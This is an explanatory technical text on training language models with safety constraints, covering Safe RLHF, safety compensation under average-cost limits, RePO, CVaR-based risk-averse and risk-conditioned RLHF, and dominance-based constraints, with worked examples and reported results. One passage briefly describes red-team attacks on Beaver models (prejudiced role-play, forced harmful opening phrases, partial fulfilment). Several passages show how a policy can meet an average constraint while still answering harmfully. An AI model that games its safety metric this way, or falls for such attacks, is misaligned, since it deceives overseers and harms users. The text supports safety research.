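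The conference version also tests a cost model trained on rankings alone. It ranked 69.5% of first-round pairs correctly, but with zero as the cut-off it got only 55.4% of the safety labels right, little better than chance. The scores of safe and harmful responses overlapped so much that no useful threshold existed. The full cost model, which also trains on classification terms, ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly, so those terms apparently helped with ranking as well.

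The ranking term also matters. Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, probably because both responses were harmful in 44% of the first-round pairs. A classifier may score two such responses about the same, whereas a ranking shows which is worse, so training can still favor the less harmful one.

### From every response to the average

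Dai and colleagues first wrote down the requirement that most people would want, which is that no response to any prompt has a cost above zero:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } y .$$

Safe RLHF first sets a limit on the cost of every response, then replaces it with a limit on the average cost over prompts and responses, $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter limit, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Training can therefore make an insult very unlikely but not impossible.

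This is a much weaker requirement. Very safe responses can now offset harmful ones, a problem known as safety compensation. A stricter threshold leaves some margin, and Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. (They write the limit with the opposite sign, so their $d$ is 3 where the threshold is −3.)

### The Lagrange multiplier

An algorithm that follows gradients can't easily work with a rule that simply forbids some policies. The Lagrangian method replaces the rule with a price. Leaving the KL penalty aside, it looks for

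$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ can make the whole expression arbitrarily low, so that policy can't be the maximum. If the policy is below the limit, the bracket is negative, the minimum lies at $\lambda = 0$, and only the reward counts. The policy that maximizes this formula is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit.

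For any given $\lambda$, training the policy is the same problem as in the previous section, with the cost in place of the toxicity score. The difference is that $\lambda$ changes as training proceeds. In the simplest scheme, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe for deep learning in general, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

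$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the threshold and falls while it is below. The researchers behind *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describe the same kind of update as standard for constrained training of language models.

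To illustrate the method, suppose the model can give only two responses to a single prompt. Response A is more helpful but harmful, with a reward of 3 and a cost of +2. Response B is less helpful but safe, with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The threshold is zero and there is no KL penalty, so at each step the policy picks the response with the higher value of $r - \lambda c$. This value is $3 - 2\lambda$ for A and $2 + \lambda$ for B, so they tie at $\lambda = 1/3$. The multiplier starts at 0.1, and the step size is also 0.1.

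| Step | Multiplier | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | A | +2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | A | +2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | B | −1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | B | −1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | A | +2 |

From step 2 on, the multiplier cycles through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy picks A one time in three. The average cost over a cycle is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so the constraint is met exactly even though a third of the answers are harmful.

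A policy that gives A with probability $p$ has an average cost of $3p - 1$, so the limit allows any $p$ up to one third. Reward increases with $p$, so an algorithm that produces a policy with one harmful answer in three has correctly solved the problem as stated.

In this example, the policy meets the limit on average over the cycle, but in practice the developer ends up with the model from a single step. That model gives only harmful answers if training stops at step 5 and none if it stops at step 4. A KL penalty softens these jumps because it makes the policy shift its probabilities gradually.

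### The update in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues use a different update, which they set out in Appendix B.3 of the 2023 version. They adjust the logarithm of the multiplier instead of the multiplier itself:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for $\mathbb{E}[c]$. The extra factor $\lambda_k$ comes from calculus, since the slope of $\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)$. With this form the multiplier can never become negative, and no cut-off at zero is necessary.

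Each update also changes the multiplier by an amount that grows more than proportionally with its current value. In the first round, Dai and colleagues started it at 1 with a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, if the average cost exceeds the threshold by 2, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 2% and a multiplier of 5 by about 10%. A very small multiplier hardly moves. In the example with A and B, starting from 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, this update needs about 36 steps to pass the tie at 1/3, while the simple update needs two. The multiplier then stays between about 0.32 and 0.36, and the policy still picks A about a third of the time. The slower response reduces the swings, but a multiplier that has fallen close to zero will take a long time to recover if the policy becomes harmful again.

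The policy update is PPO with two advantages, one for reward and one for cost. The algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by $1 + \lambda$. The division prevents a large $\lambda$ from producing huge updates and keeps the KL penalty at a constant strength relative to the combined score.

In the first round, the multiplier and the average cost behaved as intended, and the multiplier was smaller once the policy met the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows the same pattern in experiments with a DPO-based method. The multiplier rose while the cost exceeded the threshold and then fell.

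### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The starting model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It had little or no safety training and often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. This suited the experiment because annotators could compare the two kinds of answer. Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

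In each round, the current model generated three to six responses to each prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the policy. Before the second and third rounds, team members also red-teamed the latest model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They added 464 such prompts in the second round and 636 in the third, out of roughly 5,000 per round.

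One attack directly relevant to toxicity asked the model what it would argue if it were someone who thought all Muslims were dangerous. Beaver-v1 answered in character with several sentences of religious prejudice. Beaver-v3 refused, saying the request relied on stereotypes. In other attacks, the model condemned a harmful request while partly fulfilling it, or followed an instruction to begin its answer with a particular harmful phrase.

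On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, judges would therefore find Beaver-v3 more helpful in about 89% of comparisons and more harmless in about 80%. In GPT-4's comparisons, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

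The drop in harmful responses is large, and human labels support it, so it doesn't depend on the cost model that guided training. But it reflects the whole programme, not just the constraint. Each round brought new prompts, labels, and reward and cost models. The threshold became stricter after the first round, and red-teaming supplied examples of attacks that had worked. Dai and colleagues credit the red-teaming with helping to make the later models less harmful. They did not run three rounds of the same data collection with a fixed penalty in place of the constraint, which would have shown how much the constraint contributed.

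Safe RLHF also assembled its own evaluation set. It combined prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, which were held out from training. The same people wrote the held-out prompts and the training prompts, using the same tricks. The result therefore shows that Beaver-v3 resists the kinds of attack it was trained on, but not that it resists new ones.

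All conversations consisted of one question and one answer, so the experiment did not test whether a user could get harmful answers by persisting over several turns. The starting model was weak even by 2023 standards, and Dai and colleagues note that Llama 2 would probably have given better results. A model that answers harmfully half the time has far more room to improve than a chat model that has already had safety training. The harm rate combines all 14 categories, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from less toxic language.

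The work was expensive for a model of this size. Dai and colleagues report that annotation cost about $70,000 and training equipment about $120,000. Each round took about three weeks of labelling and checking, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training.

### Does a constraint beat a fixed penalty?

Dai and colleagues tested this by training models with the reward $r - \nu c$ for seven fixed weights $\nu$ (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF did better than either.

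This is surprising given the theory. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with a KL penalty, the constrained problem has the same solution as ordinary training with one particular fixed weight. The proof requires that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit. It works because the problem is convex over probability distributions, since the average reward and average cost are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty curves the objective so that it has a single maximum. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contains a similar result for Safe RLHF's own problem.

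Responses A and B show why the KL penalty matters. Without it, any fixed weight below 1/3 makes the policy always choose A, and any weight above 1/3 makes it always choose B. At exactly 1/3, all mixtures of the two score equally, so the objective doesn't favour the one that the constraint allows. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the optimal policy changes smoothly with the weight, and a fixed weight of about 0.356 yields A one time in three, as the constraint does.

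The weight of 0.356 is hard to find because small changes in it have a large effect. With a weight of 0.3, the policy would give the harmful response 73% of the time, and with 0.4 only 12%. A trainer who tried 0.01, 0.5 and 1 would see the harmful response almost always or almost never, and might well conclude that no fixed weight works.

Huang and colleagues found a way to compute the weight before training. For each candidate $\lambda$, they evaluate

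$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\,(r(x,y) - \lambda (c(x,y) - d))/\beta}\Big],$$

which needs only responses from the reference model and their scores. The slope of $D$ at any $\lambda$ equals the threshold minus the average cost of the best policy for that $\lambda$. The curve is convex, so its lowest point is easy to find, and when the limit makes a difference, the average cost there equals the threshold. A later paper, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), likewise reduces the Safe RLHF problem to a search over this one number.

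They tested it on the same Alpaca-7B reproduction with the published Beaver-v1 reward and cost models. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to compute a weight for each of eight safety targets, then trained one model per weight with a DPO-style loss. Measured safety improved about as much as predicted, and the models nearly met their targets. Because the same cost model set the targets and measured the results, the experiment confirms that the search works but doesn't show that people would find the models safer. It does show that a properly calculated fixed weight can enforce a limit.

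All seven fixed weights did worse in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, possibly because the grid was too coarse, with nothing between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2. The theory also describes the best possible policy, but real training stops before reaching it. A multiplier that changes during training might therefore lead to a better model than any constant one, much as a changing learning rate can. The KL penalty is another possible cause. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by $1 + \lambda$, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. If Dai and colleagues used that formula exactly, a weight of 100 also made the KL penalty about a hundred times weaker relative to the score.

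A more informative test would take the average multiplier from a Safe RLHF run, fix the weight at that value and train again with everything else unchanged. Human judges would also be preferable, since only GPT-4 scored the comparison. The result shows that Safe RLHF beat a rough manual search, but not that changing the weight during training is better than using a well-chosen constant.

Ramirez and colleagues make a broader case for constraints in deep learning. They accept that the right fixed penalty weight works as well as a constraint in convex problems, but point out that training a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so in some cases no fixed weight will reach the solution. How often this happens with language models remains open. Their argument about effort is easier to apply. In one example, finding the right penalty to train an image-style classifier with half its parameters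 at zero took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. For a language model with billions of parameters, that difference could determine whether anyone tunes the penalty at all.

The constrained method has its own settings, such as the starting multiplier and its learning rate, but these affect how quickly training reaches the limit, not the limit itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nonetheless returns to a fixed penalty, though in a different form, while keeping most of Dai and colleagues' training procedure.

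Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. Raising the limit is a visible decision to tolerate more harm, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 looks like routine tuning, even if it lets more insults through. Anyone with the cost model can also check whether the final policy meets the limit.

In Safe RLHF this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the threshold is in units that few people could interpret. An average cost of −3 doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful answers. Dai and colleagues also retrained the cost model in every round, so a threshold of −3 was a slightly different requirement in the third round than in the second.

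Researchers must still choose the threshold, and they do so partly by looking at the results. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reports that a looser threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless, as scored by the Beaver models, and settles on 1.495 as a good compromise. If that number is on the Beaver cost model's scale, where anything above zero counts as harmful, a policy could meet the limit with an average score in the harmful range.

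## Limits on the average, on each prompt and on the worst outputs

Setting a limit on harm requires choosing which statistic to limit as well as a threshold. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so a model can offset harmful responses with very safe ones. Researchers have since tried statistics that allow less of this offsetting, such as the average of only the harmful costs or the average cost of the worst outputs.

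### Ten responses, five statistics

Suppose a model writes ten responses. Nine are safe, with a cost of −1 each, and one is harmful, with a cost of +8. A second model writes ten slightly harmful responses, each with a cost of +0.5.

| Statistic | Nine at −1, one at +8 | Ten at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of harmful responses | 10% | 100% |
| Average of positive costs alone | 0.8 | 0.5 |
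| Average of the worst fifth | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 8 | 0.5 |

The average of positive costs counts each negative cost as zero but still divides by ten. If all five limits are set at zero, the first model meets only the limit on the average cost, and the second model meets none.

Which model is better also depends on the statistic. The first has a lower average cost and far fewer harmful responses, while the second does better on the other three measures. If the costs measured only rudeness, a developer would have to choose between a chatbot that is slightly rude to everyone and one that viciously abuses one user in ten, and the right choice would depend on who will use it.

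Every statistic in the table loses some information. For a set of ten responses, the average of positive costs is 0.8 whether one response is at +8 or eight are at +1. With one response at +8, the average of the worst tenth would still be 8 if the other nine rose from −1 to +7.

### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain safety compensation by distinguishing two standards of safety. They call a model "expected safe" if its average cost is at or below zero, and "critically safe" if every response to every prompt has a cost at or below zero. In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model is expected safe even though half of its answers are harmful.

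The scale of the cost model makes the problem worse. Costs in Safe RLHF are roughly log-odds, so lowering a response's cost from −3 to −10 cuts the chance that an annotator would call it harmful from about 5% to about 0.005%. Few readers would notice the difference, but it lowers the total cost by 7, enough to offset a plainly harmful response with a cost of +7. A policy can therefore meet the limit by making its refusals firmer while still answering other prompts harmfully.

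A trained model can also satisfy a constraint on average cost while some of its responses exceed the limit, as with responses A and B earlier. Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with a limit of zero. Its average cost on test prompts was −6.92, well within the limit, but 23% of its responses had positive costs.

### Rectified policy optimisation

Peng and colleagues want every response to have a cost at or below zero. A trainer can't check that directly, because there are far too many possible responses. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), turns the requirement into a statement about an average by replacing each negative cost with zero:

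$$c^+(x,y) = \max\big(c(x,y),\, 0\big).$$

Since $c^+$ is never negative, its average is zero only if the model never gives a harmful response. A very safe response contributes zero, the same as a barely safe one, so it can't offset anything. Apart from the usual KL penalty, RePO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[c^+(x,y)\big],$$

with a weight $\lambda$ that rises during training.

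At each step, the model responds to a batch of prompts and the algorithm sorts the responses by the sign of their cost. For safe responses, it tries only to increase the reward. For harmful ones, it subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides by $1+\lambda$, as Safe RLHF does for the whole batch. Sorting by cost is necessary because the cost advantage only measures how a response compares with the value function's estimate. A harmful response can have a negative cost advantage if it is less harmful than estimated, so setting negative advantages to zero would leave some harmful responses unpenalized.

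The algorithm then updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \eta\, \mathbb{E}[c^+],\; \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. For the ten responses with an average cost of −0.1, the simple Lagrangian update with a threshold of zero and a step size of 0.1 would lower its multiplier by 0.01. RePO's weight would rise by 0.08, because the average positive cost is 0.8. It would keep rising for as long as any harmful response remained, and it would not come down afterwards.

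Peng and colleagues stress that this weight is not a Lagrange multiplier. The theory behind the Lagrangian method, as in the proof by Huang and colleagues, usually requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit. No policy can meet that requirement here, because the limit is zero and an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative.

The weight needs a cap because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the average positive cost will never be exactly zero and an uncapped weight would grow forever. In the experiments the weight started at 1, with a maximum of 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2 3B. At 0.08 per update, it would take 175 updates to go from 1 to 15. Once the weight reaches the cap, RePO amounts to a fixed penalty on harmful responses, and the trainer has again chosen the penalty's size in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding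 a critically safe model may be impossible.

### Measuring safety compensation

Peng and colleagues tested whether compensation occurs during training by comparing RePO with Safe RLHF on the Alpaca-7B reproduction that Dai and colleagues had used. They chose a different set of training prompts for each of two experiments, so that the model's average cost began below zero in one, although nearly half of its responses were harmful, and above zero in the other. They ran each comparison five times and counted the harmful responses in every batch of 128.

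When the average was below zero from the start, Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to become safer. At the end of training, roughly 43 responses in each batch, about a third, were still harmful. With RePO, only a few per batch were. Two other experiments, one starting with an average above zero and the other with an average close to zero, gave consistent results.

These experiments show that a model can satisfy the average limit while giving many harmful answers. They don't show that an average limit must leave a third of the answers harmful, because training with a stricter threshold would have continued to penalize harmful answers.

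Peng and colleagues also compared complete training runs, including runs of Safe RLHF and of SACPO, a DPO-based method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The Beaver-v1 cost model scored the answers to one set of test prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers to 518 prompts, most of which came from other datasets and 178 of which were designed to elicit hateful speech.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Safe on hateful-speech prompts, by GPT-4o |
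|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | 42.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | 63.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instructions only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
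| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | 68.0% |

RePO has the best result in every column for both models. In the last column, which is the closest to toxicity, about a third of RePO's answers were still unsafe, so these models are far from critical safety. GPT-4o and the cost model disagree less than they appear to in the table. On 100 prompts from the cost model's own test set, GPT-4o rated 94% of the answers from the RePO-trained Alpaca model safe, close to the cost model's 96.1%. GPT-4o's overall figure is lower mainly because of the other prompts.

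RePO's average costs were lower than Safe RLHF's, even though RePO gives answers no incentive to become safer once their cost is below zero. The model probably learned a general habit of refusing or warning, which also changed answers that were already safe.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the training setups also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, they used the published Beaver-v1 model instead of training their own. They did train Llama 3.2 3B with both methods, but the policy's learning rate was 2.5 times as high with RePO. They also scaled RePO's reward term to a twentieth, which favours safety, and list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. Because the table reflects RePO's whole training setup, the batch counts are better evidence that ignoring negative costs prevents compensation.

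### Is a limit on every response too brittle?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which returned to a fixed penalty in 2025, argues that limits on every sample make optimisation brittle. Errors in the cost model could be one cause. Suppose a policy is entirely safe, but the cost model wrongly assigns a cost of +2 to 5% of its responses. The average positive cost is then 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, RePO's weight rises by 0.01 at every update until it reaches the cap, even though the policy is already safe.

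The policy can reduce this false cost only by avoiding the kinds of response the cost model misjudges, which may include good answers about sensitive subjects. Under an average limit, the same errors would hardly matter because the safe responses would outweigh them. The errors in this example are fairly mild, given that Dai and colleagues' cost models misclassified about 14% of responses in the later rounds.

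RePO's design partly addresses this problem. The algorithm penalises one average over the batch instead of enforcing a separate limit on each sample. This average fluctuates less than individual costs do, and the cap keeps errors from raising the weight indefinitely. Training also reduced the number of harmful responses in experiments that Peng and colleagues repeated with five random seeds. But the false alarms in the example would recur in every batch, so averaging doesn't remove them. Because the weight never falls, an early run of errors also has a lasting effect.

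### Training on the worst outputs

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between a limit on the average and a limit on every response. CVaR is the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, where $\alpha$ is chosen in advance. For the ten responses, CVaR is 8 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 3.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.2, and −0.1, the average of all ten, when $\alpha$ is 1. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore gives more weight to the most harmful responses.

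Chaudhary and colleagues use CVaR in risk-averse RLHF. They work with rewards, where low values are bad, so the worst cases are those with the lowest returns:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big].$$

Here $R$ is the return of a response, and $q_\alpha$ is the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of returns fall at or below. To improve this average, the algorithm ranks the responses in each batch by return and trains only on the lowest ones.

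If it did so from the beginning, the model would see almost nothing but failures and would have few good responses to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They first fine-tune the model on non-toxic text, so that it starts with some tendency to write acceptable continuations. They then introduce the selection in three phases:

1. For an initial number of iterations, the algorithm trains on the full batch, as ordinary RLHF does.
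2. It then discards the highest-return responses, and the share it keeps shrinks steadily.
3. Once the share has fallen to $\alpha$, it stays there until training ends.

A run might have 100 iterations, 100 responses in each batch and $\alpha = 0.4$. If the first phase lasts 30 iterations and the share reaches its final value at iteration 95, the algorithm uses all 100 responses at iteration 30, the worst 73 at iteration 60 and the worst 40 from iteration 95 onwards. The training step is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

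Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on the smallest GPT-2, which they list as having 117 million parameters. The model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments, and toxic-bert scored the results. The published scores, where higher means less toxic, are averages over hard prompts only.

| Model | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
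| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Quark | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The scores for the two RLHF methods are averages over three training runs. The differences between the methods, 0.36 and 0.27, are several times the standard deviations, which range from 0.03 to 0.08. The Quark row is less comparable because Lu and colleagues trained that model, a larger GPT-2, with Perspective's scores.

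Many of these scores exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. They are probably toxic-bert's raw outputs, in log-odds, with the sign reversed. If so, risk-averse training lowered the toxicity probability corresponding to the average score from about 16% to 11% on Jigsaw and from about 7% to 6% on RealToxicityPrompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already produced most of the improvement, raising the scores by 1.16 and 1.41 over the fine-tuned model.

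Chaudhary and colleagues also define hard prompts loosely, as any that score 5 or less on the same scale. In log-odds, that is a toxicity probability of about 0.7% or more. The Jigsaw selection must still contain plenty of abuse, because the untrained model's average score there corresponds to a toxicity probability of about 41%.

They also report that risk-averse RLHF outperformed ordinary RLHF on easier prompts, though its advantage was largest on the hardest ones. This is unexpected, because a method that ignores the best responses should normally do worse on average. Perplexity rose slightly in their tests on film reviews, a sign of less fluent text. They tried a larger model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, only on the film reviews, so the toxicity results come from one very small model.

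Unlike Safe RLHF, risk-averse RLHF has a single reward and no separate constraint. The fraction $\alpha$ determines which responses the algorithm trains on but doesn't set an acceptable level of toxicity. The algorithm keeps raising the lowest returns, however high they already are. Like the fixed-penalty methods, it has no set limit to satisfy, so it isn't safe reinforcement learning in the technical sense.

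The ranking also doesn't distinguish bad responses from responses to hard prompts. Suppose a model writes ten continuations of an abusive prompt, all with a toxicity of 0.4, which may be the best it can do on that prompt. It also writes ten continuations of an innocent prompt. Nine have a toxicity of zero, and one contains an insult and scores 0.3. The worst tenth of these twenty consists of two continuations of the abusive prompt, so the algorithm never trains on the insult, even though it is a clear and avoidable failure.

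### Choosing the risk level at generation time

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an objective that calculates CVaR over the worst fraction of each prompt's outputs, then averages it over prompts. In the example, the worst tenth averages 0.4 for the abusive prompt and 0.3 for the innocent prompt, so the insult now affects the objective. Because the objective still averages over prompts, a better result on one prompt can make up for a worse result on another.

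The main aim of risk-conditioned RLHF is to make the risk level $\alpha$ adjustable. The operator of a medical service might care about the worst 10% of answers, while the operator of a tool for novelists might care about typical ones. Risk-averse RLHF requires training a separate model for each value of $\alpha$. Risk-conditioned RLHF instead trains one model that receives $\alpha$ along with the prompt, so an operator can change $\alpha$ each time the model generates text.

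During training, the algorithm draws a risk level for each prompt and samples several responses. It doesn't rank them. It uses another formula for CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{z}\Big\{ z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and $z$ is a trial cut-off for the tail. Suppose the ten responses have rewards equal to minus their costs, so that nine have a reward of 1 and one has a reward of −8, and leave out the KL penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a cut-off of 0 gives −4 and a cut-off of 2 gives −7.5. The maximum is −3.5, at a cut-off of 1, and this is the average of the worst fifth.

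A second network learns to predict the best cut-off for each prompt and risk level. The policy then learns from the quantity inside the braces, calculated separately for each response. With a cut-off of 1, all nine good responses receive a value of 1. The bad one falls 9 below the cut-off, and dividing 9 by 0.2 gives a deduction of 45, so its value is −44. Training therefore strongly discourages the bad response and treats the good ones alike.

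Liu and colleagues tried three ways to give the model $\alpha$. Writing it into the prompt worked worst. Adjusting the final layer worked better, and adjusting the attention layers, which combine information from different words, worked slightly better still. The attention version added five sets of adjustments and a small network that computed how to blend them for a given $\alpha$. This added about 1% more parameters.

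The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter research model smaller than GPT-2. Liu and colleagues trained it at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The figures below are average toxicity scores from toxic-bert for the worst part of the output on RealToxicityPrompts. Each is a mean over five random seeds, and lower is better.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
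|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| Risk level written in the prompt, no training | 0.390 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.191 | 0.121 | 0.094 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, separate model for each level | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

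As Liu and colleagues set out to show, one adjustable model does almost as well as four separate ones. However, the single model trained at 0.1 also does almost as well at every level. Its scores are within 0.003 of the adjustable model's, while the standard deviations are mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. An operator who cares only about toxicity could therefore train just one model, for the worst tenth. Training at too lenient a level does increase toxicity, since the model trained at 0.9 was nearly three times as toxic in its worst 20%.

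Results were similar on prompts from the Safe RLHF project, which cover 19 categories of harm. A Beaver cost model scored the responses. The average cost of the worst 20% fell from 2.83 for the untrained model to −8.54 with risk-conditioned RLHF and −8.48 with risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.1. The adjustable setting in risk-conditioned RLHF made more difference on film reviews, where the reward was positive sentiment. On the worst 80% of reviews, the risk-conditioned model scored 0.90 and the risk-averse model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, though the scores varied widely between runs.

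Liu and colleagues also had a language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, compare the outputs for safety. On RealToxicityPrompts, it rated the separately trained models' outputs safer than the adjustable model's in 49% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the risk level, so the two approaches were about equal. This supports the toxicity scores, because Gemma was not used in training.

The reason to relax $\alpha$ is to get more helpful or more varied text, but the table doesn't measure helpfulness or variety, only toxicity. An operator would have to decide who controls the setting. If users control it, someone who wants abusive text can choose the most lenient level.

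### Comparing whole distributions of cost

CVaR still reduces the costs of a chosen fraction of outputs to one number. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses first-order stochastic dominance. By this criterion, the trained model is better if, for every cost level, it is no more likely than the reference model to exceed that level. Equivalently, when both sets of costs are sorted, the trained model's cost is no higher at any rank.

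Here are four responses from a reference model and from two trained models, sorted by cost:

| Model | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Model P | −3 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Model Q | −6 | −4 | −2 | 6 | −1.5 |

Model P passes the test because its cost is lower than the reference model's at three ranks and equal at the fourth. Model Q fails because its worst response has a cost of 6, above the reference model's 5, although its average cost is much lower. A limit on the average would favour model Q.

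Few pairs of models satisfy such a strict condition, so Chittepu and colleagues relax it. They add up the improvements across all ranks and require the total to reach a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The formula averages the trained model's improvements across all ranks, counting any rank where it gets worse as 0. Model P improves by 1, 1, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.75. Model Q improves by 4, 4 and 3 at the first three ranks and gets worse at the fourth, for an average of 2.75. With a threshold of 2, model Q would pass and model P would fail, even though only model P dominates the reference model.

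The relaxed constraint therefore allows some safety compensation. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost falls by at least $\kappa$ if the model doesn't get worse at any rank. If it gets worse at some ranks, the guaranteed fall shrinks by the size of those losses. They expect the losses to shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't require this. When a model dominates the reference model, its total improvement equals the fall in its average cost, so the constraint requires the same as a limit on the average would.

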